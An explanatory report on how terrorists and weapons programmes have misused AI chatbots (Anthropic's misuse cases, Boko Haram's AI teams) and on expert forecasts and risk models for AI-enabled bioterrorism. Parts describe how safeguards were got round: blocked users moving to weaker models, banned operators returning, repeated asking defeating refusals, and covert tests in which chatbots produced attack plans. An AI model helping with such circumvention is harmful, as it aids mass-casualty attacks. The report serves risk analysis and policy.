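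Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether one of the projects was meant to produce a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Even the user may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A company could read every message from such a researcher without finding any harmful intent.

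Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't treat the five cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. It says that, to its knowledge, no other company has published evidence of this kind. Because the cases involve professional scientists, we can learn very little from them about whether a cult like Aum could now succeed.

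### Boko Haram's AI teams

The best evidence of a terrorist organisation using AI comes from Nigeria. Boko Haram, a jihadist movement, has split into two rival factions, one aligned with Islamic State. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

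Juelich's full study came out in July. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that some of them had been technical experts or middle-ranking commanders, and that their involvement had ended in 2024. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk.

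Former members of the Islamic State faction said that foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders in using AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 members, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. They passed questions to commanders or the AI team, who sent back the answers.

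The teams used most of the well-known chatbots. They asked about captured weapons, explosives, tactics and logistics, and after attacks they asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled that the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, another described how they learned to get past the trenches around army bases. The idea came from a film and AI helped them work out how to do it, but even this fairly simple technique took repeated practice before it worked.

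These accounts are persuasive evidence that the group adopted AI, because members of two rival factions independently described training, special teams and rules about access. They are weaker evidence of what AI achieved, because former members were recalling events from at least a year earlier, and some may have heard AI's answers only second-hand. Foreign jihadists brought military experience as well as laptops, so a former fighter could easily credit AI with something the group had learned from them or from its own losses.

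Juelich's study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and according to HSToday it doesn't claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. In a passage quoted by ASIS, however, several improvements together are said to have "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have allowed, such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. That may be true, but the interviews alone can't establish it, since nobody can observe the same group without AI.

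Juelich's interviews are a good reason to drop the belief that terrorists use AI mainly for propaganda. But they fit CSIS's prediction of gradual improvement fairly well. Byman, who co-wrote that prediction, accepts in his editor's introduction to Juelich's December article that Boko Haram has used AI to make itself "more deadly". Better planning of familiar attacks can kill many people without enabling a group to carry out new kinds of attack.

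Broekaert and Webber found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI increased significantly in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). That number would rise as more people used AI, even if AI did not make plotters more capable, just as more plots involved mobile phones once phones became common.

### What these records leave out

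A company can report only the misuse it notices among its own users, and careful attackers are harder to notice. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use the same product, and the company catches 80 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones. Careful attackers would then make up about 11% of the cases it knows about, although they are half of the total. Anthropic makes the related point that openly stating a harmful aim is often a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated.

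When people run open-weight models on their own machines, the developer has no record of how they use them. Fishman, in War on the Rocks, notes that such models can run on fairly simple devices, outside the security practices of the leading AI companies. Anthropic was already losing its ability to monitor some of its cases. The Yemen group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning his account didn't stop it.

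Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI developers, including Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without any of Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies and benefits if governments act against them. But all open-weight models lack dependable safeguards, however their developers trained them.

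As open-weight models catch up, company reports could become less representative. A fall in published cases might mean that fewer people are misusing AI, or that the most careful misusers have stopped using products that a company can monitor. Interviews such as Juelich's and the contents of seized devices would help show which is happening, but they usually become available years later.

Companies also choose what to publish. A report full of disrupted plots makes a company look vigilant, and Anthropic's report supports its case for limiting its most advanced biology tools to vetted users. But Anthropic also makes the embarrassing admission that a missile programme used its product for software work, so the report isn't simply marketing. Outsiders can't check most of it, because the conversations are private and Anthropic withholds many names.

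Despite these gaps, company records can reveal secret weapons work much sooner than the usual sources. Governments and United Nations panels normally piece together such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, often long after the event, but Anthropic could see the Yemen group reacting to its failed test within hours.

### What the cases suggest about safeguards

Anthropic's safeguards seem to have worked best on the subjects they were designed for. In one biological case, they blocked high-risk work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using some of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a newer model could have. Except for one case of copying, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. This may be because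 their safeguards are stronger, or because Anthropic is worse at detecting misuse of those models.

In two of the other biological cases, the safeguards allowed most of the work. This was deliberate, because Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were specialists doing new research that could equally lead to medicines. The company concludes that no automatic filter can allow all the beneficial work in such fields and block all the harmful work, since the two can look the same. It would rather verify who its users are. That could help a great deal against outsiders, but it might not stop a university scientist who secretly intends harm.

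Bans also don't reliably stop a group. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a network that served one of the biological projects, and the operator was back within days. A ban still delays a group and may expose it to investigators.

AI companies told The New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024, the period most of Juelich's interviewees described, and this is probably true. But *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Congress's watchdog, the GAO, says that in covert tests in spring 2026, four leading chatbots' safeguards triggered but did not hold, and the chatbots assembled existing information into viable attack plans within hours.

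A model that refuses most harmful requests may still answer a group that keeps asking. ASIS reports that when the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested AI models with prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, the models refused 57% of them. If each refusal were independent, someone who made five requests would get at least one answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.57⁵). But the answer might be useless, and real refusals aren't independent, since a company that sees several suspicious requests can close the account. Juelich wants developers to test their models against organised groups that share what they learn and keep coming back, as well as against single users.

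### Whether conventional attacks deserve more attention

AI companies have put most of their effort into preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, argues that these companies are neglecting a more likely danger. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and AI could help them kill more. The piece, by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urges companies to hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons, strengthen safeguards on questions about those weapons, and work with the police to find dangerous users.

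He compares similar attacks to show how much knowledge and planning can matter. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, while he counts five deaths from the Boston Marathon bombing. Gunmen killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015, and Islamic State killed 130 in Paris the same year. But the attackers also differed in training and support. The Oklahoma City bomber was an army veteran, and the Paris attackers were a trained team backed by an organisation. The San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, and AI could have given them a better plan but not a team.

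Brobst and CSIS agree that poor logistics ruin many attacks, but Brobst thinks better planning can fix this and CSIS doubts it. The Boko Haram interviews partly support Brobst's view, at least for groups that already have fighters and commanders. His evidence about lone attackers is weaker. Police described a January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, but the attacker was a serving special forces soldier and he killed only himself.

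Nobody knows the numbers needed to tell whether the likelier danger is also the greater one. As an invented example, suppose that conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI raises the total by 5%, or 400 deaths. Suppose also that AI raises the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic that kills 10 million people from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. That adds 200 expected deaths a year (0.00002 × 10,000,000), half as many as AI adds through conventional terrorism. If the pandemic killed 100 million people, it would add 2,000 expected deaths a year, five times as many as conventional terrorism, so changing one guess can reverse which danger is greater.

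Averages also leave out whether there is time to learn from an attack. Police and governments can adapt over a series of bombings, but a pandemic could kill millions before anyone had learned from it. This is a good reason to spend more on preventing the rarer attacks than their likelihood alone would justify. The common ones still matter, and Brobst is right that companies should consider how likely a threat is as well as how bad it would be.

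Safeguards may also achieve less against conventional attacks. A weaker open-weight model can translate a manual or help with logistics, so a group that one company turns away can get this help elsewhere. People also ask many of these questions for innocent reasons, and blocking them all would inconvenience soldiers, historians and mechanics. Help with advanced biology is scarcer, at least for now, so restricting it may delay an attacker for longer. Brobst's second proposal, finding dangerous users, avoids some of these problems but requires companies to watch their customers more closely. Anthropic has recently started to address the problem he describes by adding filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

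The two dangers are also connected. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that wars between or within smaller countries produce more radicalised people with practical experience, whom AI could help to plan attacks. Boko Haram's use of AI has stayed conventional, but some of the former members Juelich interviewed were open to mass-casualty weapons. A group like this that sought such weapons would still need materials, specialists and patience, as Aum did, but it would already have a team that knows how to query an AI and commanders used to acting on the answers.

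## What experts forecast and how risk models reach their numbers

Whether rare biological attacks deserve more effort than common bombings depends on probabilities that nobody can measure directly, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, mentions a survey that US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005. Its respondents put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007, so whether such an attack happened depends on whether those bombs count. Newer surveys try to avoid this problem by defining the event in numbers.

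### Forecasts of an epidemic that people cause

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

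AI has already met that condition. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team, which the median respondent hadn't expected until after 2030. The yearly risk still may not be 1.5%, because the respondents were guessing what a high test score would mean for real epidemics.

A second FRI survey gives some reason to think they were. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of 77 forecasters and experts with the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median respondent expected 12% of novices to finish without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. This panel's initial median estimate of the risk for 2028 was also 0.3%, although o3 had passed the test months earlier. The panel was made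 up of different people from the first, but they evidently didn't think the score had raised the risk to 1.5%.

After they learned the trial results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial couldn't rule out that AI doubled novices' success.

Forecasters therefore expected AI to take years longer to pass a written test than it did, and to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did. This is a good reason to give more weight to forecasts that depend on practical results. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. The panel thought this result unlikely, and expected only 11% to succeed with AI even in 2030.

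Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The "human-caused" category included laboratory accidents, so some of the estimated risk does not involve hostile groups.

The first survey's estimate with safeguards is for a separate scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a median of 1.25% for that scenario, falling to 0.4% if companies that make synthetic genetic material are legally required to screen their customers and orders, and the most advanced models have strong safeguards and unpublished parameters. The drop is an encouraging sign that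 policy could reduce the risk, but the 0.4% doesn't describe the present, since developers keep releasing capable open-weight models.

### How improvements to several steps multiply

Experiments usually measure one part of a project at a time, but the risk depends on all the parts together. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, each with an independent 20% chance. The project would succeed 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵), or about once in 3,100 attempts. If AI doubled the chance of success at one step, the total would double to 0.064%. If it doubled the chance at all five, the total would be 32 times as high (2⁵), at about 1%. A trial that tested only one step could detect the doubling at that step but not the 32-fold increase in the total.

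The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one capable adviser could affect several steps. Suppose half of all groups have such an adviser and a 40% chance of success at every step, while the other half have no adviser and no chance at any step. The average chance at each step is still 20%. But the groups with an adviser complete all five steps about 1% of the time, so the average across all groups is about 0.5%, 16 times the result of multiplying the five averages. A risk estimate can therefore be much too low even if its figure for every step is correct.

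Relying on one AI adviser can also hurt a group. If the AI misunderstands something early on, it may repeat the mistake at every later step, whereas separate specialists might catch it.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* applies similar reasoning to how often groups attempt catastrophic terrorism, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. If all three rose by half, for example, the expected harm would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³). The paper uses phrases such as "likely or probable" rather than figures like these, and its judgements about biological attacks are the least certain. The phrases avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell whether readers who agree with the paper have the same probabilities in mind.

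### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation, has built the most detailed public model of the risk that individuals or very small groups deliberately cause an epidemic. The model leaves out states, larger organisations and diseases that don't spread between people. It multiplies six factors to get the expected number of deaths a year.

| Factor | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
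|---|---|
| Number of people with the relevant education and money | High |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | Low |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it without being stopped | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | Low |
| Deaths if it does | High |

The number of educated people comes mostly from official statistics, and the number of deaths comes from research on natural pandemics. A rating of "high" seems generous for the deaths, since Righetti's range runs from 100,000 to 10 million and there is no known deliberate pandemic. For the other factors he used past cases, interviews, surveys and comparisons with other human behaviour. To estimate how long attackers would persevere, for example, he looked mainly at bomb plots and expert forecasts, then checked his estimate against studies of dieting, gym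 membership and New Year's resolutions. He assumed that about 8% of people willing to spend a month on an attack would keep going for a year.

Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could make a known virus and the chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed in a laboratory trial by ten percentage points and helps graduates write attack plans that specialists judge satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the number of able people rises to 981,000 and the yearly chance to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to almost 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 14,000 figure is an average over possible futures, since about 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic and the toll in the other year could be in the millions.

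The 1% estimate for this scenario assumes a laboratory gain that no public trial has yet shown, so it is not a forecast for today's models.

In the model, the number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are several times as likely to attempt such an attack as the less educated people whom AI would make able. Amodei assumes the opposite, that highly trained people have the most reason for restraint. If all 981,000 people were as likely to try as Righetti's biologists, the yearly risk would rise to nearly 6% (981,000 × 0.0000003 × 0.2). Bruce Ivins was a trained scientist, but one suspected attacker is too little evidence to show whether Righetti or Amodei is right.

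Righetti also assumes that better odds would make people without a biology doctorate twice as willing to try. Multiplying his central figures without this assumption gives a risk with AI that is about 40% lower. He shows how strongly ability and willingness interact by changing his estimates for science graduates, first separately and then together. If 10% of them could succeed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year, and if one in a million were willing, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. Laboratory trials can improve the estimate of ability, but no trial can measure how many people would want to try.

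Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, at 0.1% a year without the extra AI help and 0.6% with it. But they had read his draft, which may have drawn their estimates towards his. He had also used FRI's 2025 survey as one of his sources, and FRI recommended the five superforecasters based on their answers to it. The similar results from FRI and GovAI therefore support each other much less than results from two independent studies would.

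### Why a larger panel gave higher numbers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The category of weapons and cyberattacks tied with dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. It was also the most common choice when all the experts named their top three concerns, although only 26.8% picked it.

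On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and 12% if they made practical, affordable efforts. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times FRI's baseline, but the two estimates concern very different events.

| Source | Event | Main estimate | Under a different assumption |
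|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Parry and colleagues | The same, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% a year | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as successful |
| Righetti | Epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% a year | About 1% if AI passes two tests |
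| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks | 21% in five years | 12% with practical countermeasures |

Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. An attack ten times as costly as the 2017 Russian cyberattack would roughly reach the financial threshold even if it killed no one. The category also includes states and autonomous weapons, so the kind of hostile groups that FRI and GovAI worry about account for only part of the 21%.

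The way researchers combine answers also affects the result. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. FRI reported medians, while the Delphi study reported means, which a few very high estimates can raise.

The panel's other answers are another reason to treat its estimates with caution. Even with countermeasures, it gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and it gave environmental harm the same 12% as weapons and cyberattacks. People often struggle to use very small probabilities, which may be why the panel rated nothing below 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, although the top few risks are too close together for their order to mean much.

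### Risks that nobody has listed

Every estimate so far begins with an event someone has already imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI, because analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster they haven't listed. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Before September 2001, for instance, most hijackers had wanted to bargain, so analysts who relied on past cases had little reason to expect hijackers who wanted to crash the plane.

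One proposal is to invent and refine possible catastrophes systematically, then combine these scenarios with numerical estimates. The US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

This could expose gaps in a model like Righetti's, which is precise about one kind of attack and so can't give the total risk. But listing more scenarios doesn't make their probabilities more accurate. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true, so insurers could charge too much to cover a vivid scenario. Insurers have more at stake than most forecasters because they lose money if they charge too little, but if no such attack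 ever happens, they may never find out that they charged too much.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, assumes that an attack has occurred and looks for the mistakes that led to it. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, examine how choices by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may occur.

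The predictions would test the authors' account of how such an attack comes about, including whose decisions made it possible. They can't test how likely an attack is, and a decade without one would neither confirm nor refute them. A single attack would also be a weak test of the whole set, because if each prediction had an even chance of coming true by luck, independently of the others, at least seven of the nine would do so about 9% of the time. Committing to them beforehand is still valuable, because after an attack nearly everyone will be tempted to say that it confirmed what they already thought.

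### What the people issuing warnings know and stand to gain

Some prominent experts have given warnings instead of numbers. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). It asked the US Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, one of the protections in FRI's survey. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* quotes the letter's central claim, that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode". A person could sign that statement whether they put the chance at 2% or 60%.

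The executives see unpublished test results and records of misuse, so their opinion about the knowledge barriers deserves more attention than their views on how many people want such weapons. They also have something to gain, because the rule they requested would place little burden on AI companies and make them look responsible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, observes that their own technology helped to create the threat, yet the rule would mainly bind a different industry. But the letter also carried some risk for them, because publicly admitting that AI may weaken these barriers gives legislators a reason to regulate AI.

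Other signatories have different interests. Quartz (2026) lists scientists, national security officials and executives of companies that make synthetic genes. Those executives know their industry's weaknesses better than any AI company does, but a firm that already screens its orders would benefit from a law that made cheaper competitors do the same. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, also signed. He has no comparable product to sell, so his support is better evidence that the proposal is sensible. He could support it without sharing the executives' view of the danger, because screening could be worthwhile even if AI added very little to the risk.

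AI leaders' private remarks might reveal more about their beliefs than their public warnings do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that when its journalists privately ask these leaders which AI risk worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen. This makes it less likely that the public warnings are only a performance, although people choose their words for journalists in private too. The leaders were also naming their worst fear rather than the event they thought most likely, and Axios says a deadly pathogen isn't a likely scenario.

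Ken McCallum runs MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which can draw on informants, intercepted messages and seized devices that companies and academics rarely see. He therefore knows more than they do about would-be attackers, though less about the AI models. In his annual threat update on 13 October 2026, he warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A year earlier he had said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and studying targets, according to the Californian broadcaster KION.

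McCallum has institutional reasons to sound worried. MI5 opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, and a serious threat helps to justify its budget. The head of a security service also suffers far more for missing an attack than for warning about one that never comes. Because he had little reason to play down the danger, his statement that the feared outcome has not happened is more credible than his warning. That statement still depends on MI5's ability to detect such plots, and the Japanese police were slow to detect Aum's.
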